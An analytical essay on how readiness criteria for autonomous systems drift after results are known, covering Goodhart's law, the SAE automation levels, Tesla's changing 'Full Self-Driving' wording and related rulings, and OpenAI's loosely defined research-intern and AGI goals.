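# How definitions of "ready" for autonomous systems shift toward what has been built, and how to fix success criteria in advance

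## What a readiness criterion is made of

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task with little or no human control, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery robot or a software agent that does research. Before such a system goes into service, or before its developer tells customers and regulators that it could, somebody has to decide that it is ready. The full rule for judging this is called a readiness criterion. It includes a measure, such as a crash rate or a test score, but also where the test takes place, who may help and what counts as a failure. The measure means little until those other parts are settled. A system can therefore come to count as ready because it got better or because part of the rule changed.

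An invented case shows how much the rule leaves open. A company wants to run a delivery robot on a university campus, and in April the university tests it on 100 deliveries. The robot must work unattended, in all weather, with no human help, and reach the right door within 30 minutes. It passes if its success rate is no more than 5 percentage points below that of the campus's own couriers, who manage 95%, so it needs at least 90%. The robot succeeds 84 times and fails the test. In seven of the 16 failures, a remote worker has to confirm that a road is clear, after which the parcel arrives on time. Six other parcels arrive without help but take between 30 and 40 minutes, and three never arrive. Twenty of the 100 deliveries take place in rain, and ten of those fail.

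In October the company announces that the robot has passed, although it runs the same software as in April. Any one of the following changes to the rule could have led to the announcement.

| Part of the criterion | Rule in April | Rule in October | Result for the same robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the claim | "Ready" means fit to replace couriers | "Ready" means fit for a trial with an attendant walking behind | Still 84%, but the 90% bar belongs to a claim that nobody is making any more |
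| Operating conditions | All weather | Dry days only | 74 of 80, or 92.5% |
| Permitted human help | None | A remote worker may confirm that a road is clear | 91% |
| What counts as failure | Arrival after 30 minutes | Arrival after 40 minutes | 90% |
| Threshold | At most 5 points below the couriers | At most 12 points below | 84% against a bar of 83% |
| Comparator | The campus's couriers, at 95% | An outside courier firm, at 88% | 84% against a bar of 83% |
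| Judge and date | The university, on one set of runs in April | The company, on its best set of runs by October | A pass by luck, given enough tries |

Changing the judge and date can affect whether the robot passes. If its true success rate is 84%, it will still complete 90 or more deliveries in a fresh set of 100 about 6% of the time. A company that can repeat the test eleven times and report the best set therefore has roughly an even chance of passing. A new judge can matter even without repeats, because somebody has to decide whether a delivery failed or a student was just standing in the way.

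Several of these changes might be sensible. A university that only wants parcels moved on dry days loses nothing by testing on dry days, and the 92.5% figure is accurate. But the word "passed" is misleading, because anyone who remembers April will take it to mean that the robot improved. Metric drift is any change to a readiness criterion made after the results are known or easy to foresee, whether the change makes the test harder or easier, and whatever the motive.

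Real criteria have the same parts, though developers do not always state them all. PlusAI (2025), which develops driving software for trucks, published its criterion about two years before a commercial launch planned for Texas in 2027. Before launch, the company requires 100% "safety case readiness", a measure of how complete its structured argument for the truck's safety is, and more than 90% "remote assistance free trips". A trip qualifies only if the truck drives a specified commercial route from departure to arrival with no intervention from a remote operator or a safety driver on board. PlusAI thus set the claim, the conditions, the permitted help, the failures and the thresholds in advance, but its measures include no comparison with human truckers, and it reports its own scores.

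A year later, PlusAI (2026) had the same two targets and reported 93.4% safety case readiness, up from 86%, and 85.2% remote assistance free trips, up from 76%. But the definitions were shorter, and the one for trips, "completed without remote operator intervention", no longer mentioned the safety driver. This is weak evidence that the company now counts trips differently, since press releases get trimmed. Still, if trips with a safety driver takeover now qualified, the figure could rise with no change in the truck, and someone with only the two announcements could not rule that out. The choice of unit also matters. The company reports that its trucks drove 99.8% of their miles autonomously, which sounds much closer to finished than 85.2% of trips. The mileage figure is higher because a brief intervention disqualifies a whole trip but affects very few miles.

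### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Both PlusAI's trip count and the robot's delivery score are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about. The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy, and the economist Charles Goodhart recounts its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a throwaway line and had only limited observation to back it.

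Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by Strathern. It is broader than the original, which concerned a statistical relationship that a policymaker relies on.

The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, and arguably earlier. His law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell was thinking of people who respond to a number because their pay or standing depends on it. In one of his examples, teaching contractors in Texarkana whose fees depended on pupils' gains on a test taught the pupils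 the answers to questions that would be on it. The contractors argued that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that are often all called Goodhart's law. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and accepts any state of the world *s* in which M(*s*) reaches a threshold *c*.

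Two of the mechanisms require only selection for high values of the metric M. In the regressional variant, M equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for M also selects for noise. A firm that tests fifty versions of its driving software and ships the one with the fewest errors has selected partly for good driving and partly for an easy week on the roads. If true quality and noise both follow bell curves of equal width, only half of the winner's measured lead over the average is real, in expectation. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. For example, the number of times safety drivers take over might track crash risk well while takeovers happen daily, but poorly once they happen twice a year in situations nobody has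 met before.

In the other two variants, somebody's action breaks the link. In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks it. If a company tells its safety drivers to take over less often, the takeover count will fall while the vehicle drives exactly as before. In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals breaks it. A supplier that finds out which forty addresses a customer will use for the acceptance test can tune its robot to those forty. Sometimes the regulator has created the other party's motive, as in the possibly legendary story that people in India bred cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones.

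### A fixed system and a moving measure

In the standard Goodhart case, engineers, drivers or suppliers change *s* to meet a fixed measure M and threshold *c*, in Manheim and Garrabrant's notation. In metric drift, people change the criterion while the system stays the same. The campus robot does not change between April and October. The company gets its pass by altering M to count a 35-minute delivery as a success, lowering *c* from 90% to 83%, or dropping rainy days from the set of states that the rule covers.

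Goodhart effects and drift call for different remedies. A tester worried about Goodhart effects looks for a better proxy, or one the builders cannot anticipate. A better proxy does little against drift, because anyone who can replace a poor measure after the fact can also replace a good one. The remedy for drift is a record of the original rule, so that others can see when it changes and work out how much of a reported gain came from the change.

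Pressure to report progress can lead a team to do either. Engineers who must show their board a milestone by December can tune the robot to the test addresses, or they can question whether rain belongs in the test. Goodhart saw something close to this in public authorities, which often want to show that they have met the targets they set. *Goodhart's law* describes them either changing their own behaviour or being lenient about manipulation by those they regulate, so that they can claim a "success". An authority that is lenient in this way applies the written rule less strictly without changing its wording.

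Manheim discusses several protections against gaming, including secrecy, randomization and choosing the metric only after the work is done. Choosing late works because nobody can game a measure that does not exist yet, but it also lets whoever picks the measure fit it to what has been built. Preregistration, a dated record of the criterion from before the results exist, prevents this but gives the builders a fixed target that they can game. Much seems to depend on who does the choosing. Picking the test routes after a robot is finished is a safeguard if an outside examiner does it, but not if the company picks them for its own robot.

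### The SAE levels of driving automation

Engineers working on road vehicles have a common vocabulary for two of the seven parts, permitted human help and operating conditions. It comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard that sorts driving features into six levels by how they divide the driving between the person and the system. Level 0 is no automation, and at Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. Disputes about readiness mostly concern Levels 2 to 5.

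At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be able to take over at any moment. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), and the driver is always responsible, even if they rarely have to do anything.

At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its operating conditions. The person may stop watching the road but has to take over when the system signals. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) explains that the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upward, which is one reason carmakers have kept the conditions so narrow. Until recently the German systems worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways. BMW is dropping its version from the revised 7 Series this year,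 and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS.

A Level 4 system also handles its own emergencies. If something fails, or the vehicle is about to leave its operating conditions, the system brings it to a safe stop without needing a person to stand ready. According to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a person may have to drive when prompted to keep a Level 3 trip safe, but at Level 4 only to reach the destination. The robotaxi company Waymo operates at Level 4, and by its own count its vehicles had driven more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026, as Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports. Level 5 removes the limits on conditions, so the system can drive anywhere in its region that a typically skilled person could. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация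 беспилотных авто по SAE*, a summary by the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

SAE International explicitly warns against treating the levels as a ladder of readiness. A higher level is not a better one, and people can learn little from a level without knowing the operating conditions, called the "operational design domain" in the standard. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, though building a Level 3 car for mixed traffic and bad weather is a much harder technical problem.

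In the standard's words, levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can conclusively confirm it. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel and corrects it, and the label can be correct years before the vehicle is fit to drive without that person. SAE International also advises against the word "self-driving", because people use it for a vehicle with no driver present, for one in which no user is doing the driving, and for one in which the system does any part of the driving.

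## Keeping a name while changing what it promises

People already use "self-driving" in several senses, so a company can keep the word while changing what it means by it. Typically, a company sells a product under an ambitious name and at first gives the name an equally ambitious meaning, for example a car that needs no driver anywhere. When the product falls short, the company keeps the name, since customers know it and some have already paid for it, and rewrites the explanation, often a sentence at a time, until it fits the product. Each rewrite can be more accurate than the last, but people who remember only the name will think the company delivered the self-driving car it promised.

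A change of meaning is harder to notice than most of the changes to the campus robot's test, because there may be no number to compare. If a university lowers a pass mark from 90% to 83%, anyone can look up both figures, but to detect a change of meaning, somebody has to find the old explanation, date it and compare it with the new one.

### The self-driving car

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, argues that the phrase "self-driving car" has changed in this way across a whole industry. As he remembers it, the phrase once meant a car that could drive with no human driver, on board or remote. People mostly pictured a family car whose owner would tell it where to go. Now they mean a taxi service that works like Uber without the driver, in cities a company has chosen. He thinks the same has happened to "flying car", which used to mean a vehicle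 that could both drive on roads and fly. It now means an electric helicopter with several rotors that would carry passengers between fixed landing sites.

Brooks expects humanoid robots to be redefined next. Companies are promising walking machines with human-like dexterity, and one chief executive has forecast that they will be in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks predicts that wheels will replace the legs, that grippers or suction cups will replace many of the hands, and that people will still call the results humanoid robots. He writes that most of the early companies will close and the rest will redefine their work, "without renaming it, to something more achievable".

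The forecast is plausible, but it would be easy to count as fulfilled. Between 2012 and 2018, Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots that he calls humanoid, though they had only upper bodies. If robots without legs already counted as humanoid then, calling a wheeled robot humanoid in 2030 will be weak evidence that the word's meaning has changed. A fairer test would compare a company's robot in 2030 with what that company is promising today.

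Critics can reply that Brooks defines self-driving cars more strictly than most people do. A passenger who gets into an empty car and gets out at her destination would probably agree that the car drove itself, even if a remote worker advised it once on the way. Brooks's predictions of 1 January 2018, whose text he has left unchanged, partly support the critics. Under the heading of self-driving cars, he gave dates for several kinds of driverless taxi. He predicted a service with fixed pick-up points and restrictions on weather and time of day no earlier than 2021, and one with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, "even in a restricted geographical area", no earlier than 2032. So a taxi confined to part of one city was already a familiar kind of self-driving car in 2018, when, on his account, people mostly had a family car in mind.

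Those entries also don't mention remote staff. Brooks holds that in 2018 "self-driving car" implicitly meant one that needed no further human input. This affects his score because he accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he expected no earlier than 2032. He does not treat it as that service, because people still help the cars, and in 2025 he added a scoring category for such cases. The change could be metric drift towards a harder test, or the condition may have been so obvious in 2018 that nobody wrote it down. The table alone is not enough to tell which.

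Tesla's statements to its customers are better evidence for Brooks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), from a lawsuit by Tesla buyers, collects statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. In January 2016 he wrote that within two years an owner in Los Angeles should be able to summon a car from New York. That October he said Tesla would be able to demonstrate a drive from Los Angeles to Times Square by the end of 2017, "without the need for a single touch", including for charging. In May 2017 he wrote that the plan was still on and any Tesla built since the previous October would be able to make the trip. In 2019 he wrote that Tesla "could have gamed" the journey the year before, but that when it did the drive, every owner of the package would be able to do it too.

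So people were discussing both a private car that goes anywhere and a taxi restricted to a certain area. The taxi arrived, while owners of private cars still have to supervise them, and people kept using the phrase for the version that worked. This account is milder than Brooks's, since nobody had to redefine anything. But a person who formed her expectations in 2016 is still misled when she hears today that self-driving cars are here.

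### Tesla's wording since 2016

Changes in what "Full Self-Driving" promises are easier to date than changes in what "self-driving car" means, because one company, Tesla, has sold the option since 2016 and has described it in writing throughout. Tesla (2016) announced on 19 October of that year that all the cars it was producing had full self-driving hardware, and that full autonomy would make a Tesla substantially safer than a human driver. Musk told a press conference the same day that the hardware was sufficient for Level 5, the level with no limits on conditions. Full autonomy still needed software and regulatory approval. Thomas LoSavio, the lead plaintiff in the buyers' lawsuit, paid $3,000 for the package in early 2017, on top of $5,000 for a lesser one called Enhanced Autopilot.

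In early 2019 Tesla rewrote the description of full self-driving on its website, and The Drive's *Tesla Transforms "Full Self-Driving" and "Tesla Network" Language* compared the old and new versions. Tesla had originally stated that all its cars had the hardware for full self-driving "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". It now wrote that the hardware could provide Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, "today" and full self-driving "in the future". Tesla also removed a statement that it believed the system would be at least twice as safe as the average driver, and a sentence about owners earning money with their cars on a planned ride-hailing service.

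Some edits made the promise smaller, but one made its condition more specific. Tesla replaced a general reference to validation with a statement that people could use the features without supervision only once "billions of miles" had shown them to be far more reliable than human drivers.

The stronger claims continued after 2019. According to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), a statement by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Tesla was advertising "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021 as part of a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV brought a case against the company in November 2023, and Tesla afterwards changed the name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The US District Court found that Tesla removed the claim about hardware from its Autopilot page in August 2024. On a 2024 earnings call,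 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computer in older cars whose owners had bought the package. He added that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package".

Tesla's current product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes a car that can drive "almost anywhere" under its owner's supervision, though the driving features do not make the car autonomous. The driver turns them on by tapping a button marked "Start Self-Driving".

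Adding "Supervised" did make the name more accurate. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) describes the new name as a clarification that the system needs a supervising driver, and anyone who buys the package now can see that from the name. The new name is less helpful to a buyer like LoSavio, who paid for what his car would be able to do later. The supervised product has nearly the same name as the unsupervised one he says he expected, which makes it easy to think that Tesla has delivered the unsupervised one.

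### The definition in the 2025 pay award

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved, by about 77% of votes cast, a pay award for Musk of up to 423.7 million shares, worth an estimated $87.75 billion. Part of the award can depend on sales of Full Self-Driving (FSD), so the contract has to define the term. The award agreement is in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) and was also attached to the proxy statement sent to shareholders before the vote. It defines FSD as "an advanced driving system, regardless of the marketing name used", that can perform "transportation tasks that provide autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions".

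Two phrases account for most of the change since 2016. "Specified driving conditions" allows limits on where and when the system works, whereas Level 5 has none. "Or similar" allows a system that is not autonomous to qualify. The current product very probably meets the definition, but only because of "or similar", since Tesla tells owners that the product does not make their car autonomous.

| Wording | What the car can do | What the person does | Safety |
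|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 launch | Has the hardware for Level 5, so it can eventually drive anywhere | Nothing, once the software is ready | "Substantially greater" than a human driver's |
| 2019 website | Autopilot now, full self-driving "in the future" | Supervises until the system has proved reliable | "Far in excess of human drivers" before supervision can end |
| Current product page | Drives "almost anywhere" | Supervises at all times | Fewer collisions than Teslas driven without it |
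| 2025 pay award | "Autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions" | Not specified | Not specified |

How much the loose definition matters depends on what Musk has to achieve under it. The award comes in 12 equal tranches. For the first, Tesla must reach a market value of $2 trillion and meet any one of 12 operational milestones. Each further tranche requires a higher market value, up to $8.5 trillion, and one more milestone. Eight of the milestones are targets for adjusted EBITDA, a measure of annual profit before interest, tax and some other costs. The other four concern products.

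One product milestone is 10 million active FSD subscriptions, as a daily average over three consecutive months. Free trials do not count, but a one-off purchase does, and a customer with two subscriptions counts twice. Because the definition of FSD allows a supervised system, Tesla could reach this milestone without any customer's car driving unsupervised.

The milestone of 1 million robotaxis is much stricter. Tesla, or someone acting for it, must have a daily average of a million in commercial operation over three months, and each must offer transport "without a human driver in the vehicle". Tesla's supervised product cannot meet that condition. The definition still leaves some room for interpretation. It does not exclude remote drivers or an employee in the passenger seat, and Brooks notes that employees rode there in Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin. It also covers later vehicles if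 Tesla intends them to provide "similar functionality". The directors who administer the award have the final say on such questions and must decide them in good faith.

Musk can earn tranches from September 2028 without reaching the required number of milestones if an event outside Tesla's control substantially damages its chances of reaching the subscription, robotaxi or humanoid robot goal, as long as the market value has held up for a year. The agreement lists laws and regulations that restrict FSD or robotaxis among the events that can qualify. A regulator who kept the cars off the road because she doubted they were ready could therefore free Musk from having to reach the milestone.

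Defenders of the award can fairly point out that every tranche has a market value target, and Tesla cannot reach a market value of $2 trillion by defining a word loosely. Their argument is weaker on profit. The full award also requires $400 billion of adjusted EBITDA in each of three separate years, but the four product milestones are enough for the first four tranches, up to a market value of $3.5 trillion, without any profit milestone.

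A ten-year contract also needs a definition that still applies if the product is renamed, and Tesla did rename it in Europe within a year of the vote. That is a good reason to include "regardless of the marketing name used", but not "or similar". Tesla also wrote these definitions before anyone knew whether it would reach the milestones, so the definition of FSD has not drifted as a criterion for Musk's pay, although it has drifted from what the company told buyers in 2016.

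### Regulators and courts on the name

Tesla has lost on the name before California's regulator and won on related claims in a federal appeals court. The outcomes differ largely because the cases were about different issues.

An administrative law judge heard the California case over Tesla's product names in July 2025. In December, the California DMV adopted the judge's conclusion that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling, which places the names in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days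 to deal with "Autopilot". In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using that term in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

Tesla sued the DMV in the same month. It had already complied with the ruling, and Creative Bloq's *Tesla insists it isn't guilty of false advertising* calls the challenge curious. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) explains that Tesla wants the right to use both old names again. Tesla argues that every buyer and user saw "clear and repeated statements" that the car still needs a driver with these features. The DMV replied that it would defend the decision in court.

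Similar warnings had already helped Tesla against a group of investors. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a lower court's rejection of their claims about how Tesla marketed its driving features. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the judges noted Tesla had told people the technology needed a "fully attentive driver". The judges took Musk to mean that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it, which is a much weaker claim than saying the car is safer than a person.

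In the buyers' lawsuit, the US District Court gave the warnings less weight because the complaint concerned a promise about the future. Tesla's manuals and contracts described what the cars could do at the time. A customer could believe those descriptions and still think her car had the hardware to drive itself once regulators agreed. Tesla also told buyers on its website that self-driving depended on software validation and regulatory approval, and the plaintiff produced evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a vehicle at Level 3 or above in California. The court's reasoning seems right, because an accurate warning about what a product can do now does not withdraw a promise about what it will do later. The same reasoning applies to any product sold on its future capabilities.

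The court allowed the buyers to sue as a class in August 2025, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in October 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the appeals court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the hardware claim on Tesla's website. The courts have not yet decided whether the claim was false. Other buyers had sued over the same claims in June, and their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Tesla charged up to $15,000 for the option.

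In Europe, Tesla has changed the name to fit the product. Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of the system in April 2026 and stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". By October, Tesla was calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while it sought approval in more countries, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). It kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US site.

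## Goals defined only when they fall due

Buyers could sue over "Full Self-Driving" partly because Tesla had described in writing, years earlier, what the cars would be able to do. But sometimes a company announces that it will have a certain kind of system by a certain month and doesn't write down what counts as having one until that month arrives. By then its staff have been using the system for some time and know roughly what it can do.

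When a company defines a goal only once it falls due, nobody can show that the company lowered its standard, because it had not set one. Suppose the maker of the campus robot had promised a "courier-grade" robot by October and then explained, in October, that courier-grade means 84 successful deliveries in 100. That definition might be sensible, but the company could have given an equally sensible one for a robot that managed 75, so the university learns very little from hearing that the robot is courier-grade.

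### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced a goal of this kind in a livestream on 28 October 2025. According to the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was planning for AI research interns by September 2026 that would be "quite capable" and would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. The chief executive, Sam Altman, called the goal "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant". Neither gave a test for whether the goal had been met. Both acknowledged that they might miss the date, and Altman said OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

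In March 2026, MIT Technology Review described the intern as a system that would take on specific research problems "by itself". Pachocki himself described a system you could "delegate tasks to that would take a person a few days", a phrase The Decoder also quotes. In April he spoke of it working "mostly autonomously". On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal and gave a definition in the next sentence.

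| Date | Description of the intern | Human help it allows |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, livestream | "Intern-level"; will "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" | Not stated |
| March 2026, MIT Technology Review | Takes on specific problems and tasks that would take a person a few days | None suggested: it works "by itself" |
| April 2026, Pachocki | Works "mostly autonomously" | Some, but no amount given |
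| September 2026, announcement | Carries out "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | It works "under human direction" |

The task length stayed the same from March to September, which counts in OpenAI's favour, because shortening it to "a few hours" would have made the goal easier to meet. But the description of human help changed from "by itself" to "under human direction".

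OpenAI's defenders can reasonably reply that interns are supervised almost by definition, and that a student in a laboratory is still an intern when she asks questions and gets corrected. "Under human direction" could also mean only that a person chooses the task, and the system might still do the work by itself. The phrase "by itself" also came from a magazine article rather than a published criterion.

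This reply is persuasive about the word "intern", but it leaves open how much help is too much. OpenAI's definition covers both an intern whom a supervisor corrects once a week and one who needs correcting every hour, which are very different situations for the supervisor.

### The evidence from September

OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", which suggests there was a pass mark. In its announcement, OpenAI reported many measurements but didn't specify which of them determined whether the goal was met or what value was enough.

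Several of them concern how much researchers use agents, which here are mostly programs that write and run code over many steps. In mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, even if the work leads to a dead end. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread this as a measure of output, telling readers of Fortune that the agents were producing more than three days of "research output" for each day that a human researcher works.

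The usage figures are relevant to the October 2025 version of the goal, which was about accelerating researchers and using a lot of computing power. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, and fewer people were asking for help in one of the main internal support channels. OpenAI concluded that its findings fit a common impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. It also pointed out that it had far more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway, and that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these numbers. OpenAI has a reasonable case that it met the goal as worded on the livestream, but that case rests on its staff's impression.

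The evidence on completed tasks is more relevant to the September definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in its researchers' sessions with agents would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention.

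Given that last finding, the success rate falls by more than half if a task counts as a success only when nobody steps in. OpenAI had never said publicly whether it would count tasks completed with help as successes.

OpenAI's definition also gives no success rate for the tasks that take a "few days." Read literally, a system that "can carry out" research tasks, "including" some that take days, needs to have completed only a few of the long ones. Someone who heard in March that she would be able to delegate such tasks probably expected it to work most of the time.

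Researchers already had a way to make this precise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the "50% time horizon". An AI system's horizon is how long people typically take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. Pachocki used a similar idea in the livestream when he said current models had a horizon of about five hours and cited their results in a programming olympiad, but he did not give a success rate for the September goal.

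Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and then graded itself. The late definition seems a more serious problem than the self-grading. With no earlier test to apply, an outside assessor brought in that September could only have checked the system against a description OpenAI had just written.

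### The November figures

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November, is more informative because it separates out tasks that agents completed on their own. The agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

This was a stricter way of counting than the September definition required, and closer to "by itself". OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing numbers that make its earlier claim look less impressive. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI also changed its methodology between the two reports, so the November figures don't continue the September charts. The figures for agent use aren't directly comparable either, because October's 5.7 was the number of workdays agents ran per researcher per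 calendar day, while the 3.1 reported in September was a ratio to days of human labour.

Even within the November series, better agents may not account for the whole rise. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. In principle, this effect could be very large. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If easy tasks go from 22% to 60% of everything delegated, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%.

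There are signs that the mix did move in this direction. In September OpenAI reported that agents' work had grown notably between January and August in technical help and in monitoring training runs, both of which agents do well. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring and 72% for answering technical questions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. It was 35% for launching training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

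Still, the mix probably does not explain everything. OpenAI measured the growth in those areas by the amount of text agents produced, not the number of tasks, and other kinds of work grew too. Researchers were also delegating longer and more complex tasks over the year, which would tend to hide improvement. And the success rate rose in both length ranges while OpenAI was releasing stronger models. A breakdown by task type for March as well as October would help show how much of the gain was real.

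Whether these figures support the September claim depends on the success rate required. In October, agents could complete tasks of a few hours at a success rate of around 50%. Naam prefers 80%, at which he estimates that OpenAI's agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the data upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Three working days is 90 times as long. But Naam also reproduces an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd, based on benchmark scores, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is four or five working days, which would support the claim of "a few days".

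The same goal looks easily met on one test and far from met on another. Naam's test has the advantage of using real work, which tends to be messier than benchmark tasks. But his 80% threshold may be too demanding for an intern. Nobody has published how often human interns at OpenAI finish a four-hour task without help, and the rate could well be below 80%.

One of OpenAI's own surveys comes closer to what most people would want to know about an intern. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus an AI model from 2024. The sample is small and the researchers all work for OpenAI, but the result is decent evidence that the agents are at least as useful as an intern. It would have meant much more if OpenAI had announced a survey like this as its test in October 2025, with a pass mark and a question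 about human interns.

### The goal for 2028

OpenAI still has time to do this for its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the livestream, Pachocki described it as "fully automated" and capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Altman argued that it was more useful to name this goal and "define what that means" than to seek a definition of artificial general intelligence that would satisfy everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision".

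The new phrase may not be a retreat. OpenAI also wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop their own successors. That is a good reason to keep people in charge of an automated researcher, however capable it becomes. But the phrase would fit a system whether or not it needs supervision. OpenAI could avoid the ambiguity by stating separately what the system must be able to do unaided in a test and how closely people will supervise it in practice.

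Current agents could well fail such a test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI has automated the execution of research more than the choice of what to research. In the November report, pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the model released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. By 2028 it may be hard to tell who came up with an idea, so a criterion that depends on this should also explain how to decide it.

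### Artificial general intelligence in the Microsoft agreements

On the day of the livestream in which Altman made his remark about artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI announced new commercial terms with Microsoft, its largest corporate backer. Some of those terms depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but does not say how to measure this. Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft had rights only to pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would determine when OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights to new technology by announcing that it had met its own loosely worded goal.

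In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This makes sense as a contract term because it protects an investor from losing access before it has had its return, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A popular product built on fairly ordinary AI could earn $100 billion, while a far more capable system might never do so if competitors offered something similar and drove the price down. The definition also leaves room for dispute, since somebody would have to judge what a system "could" earn.

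The October 2025 terms instead required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision.

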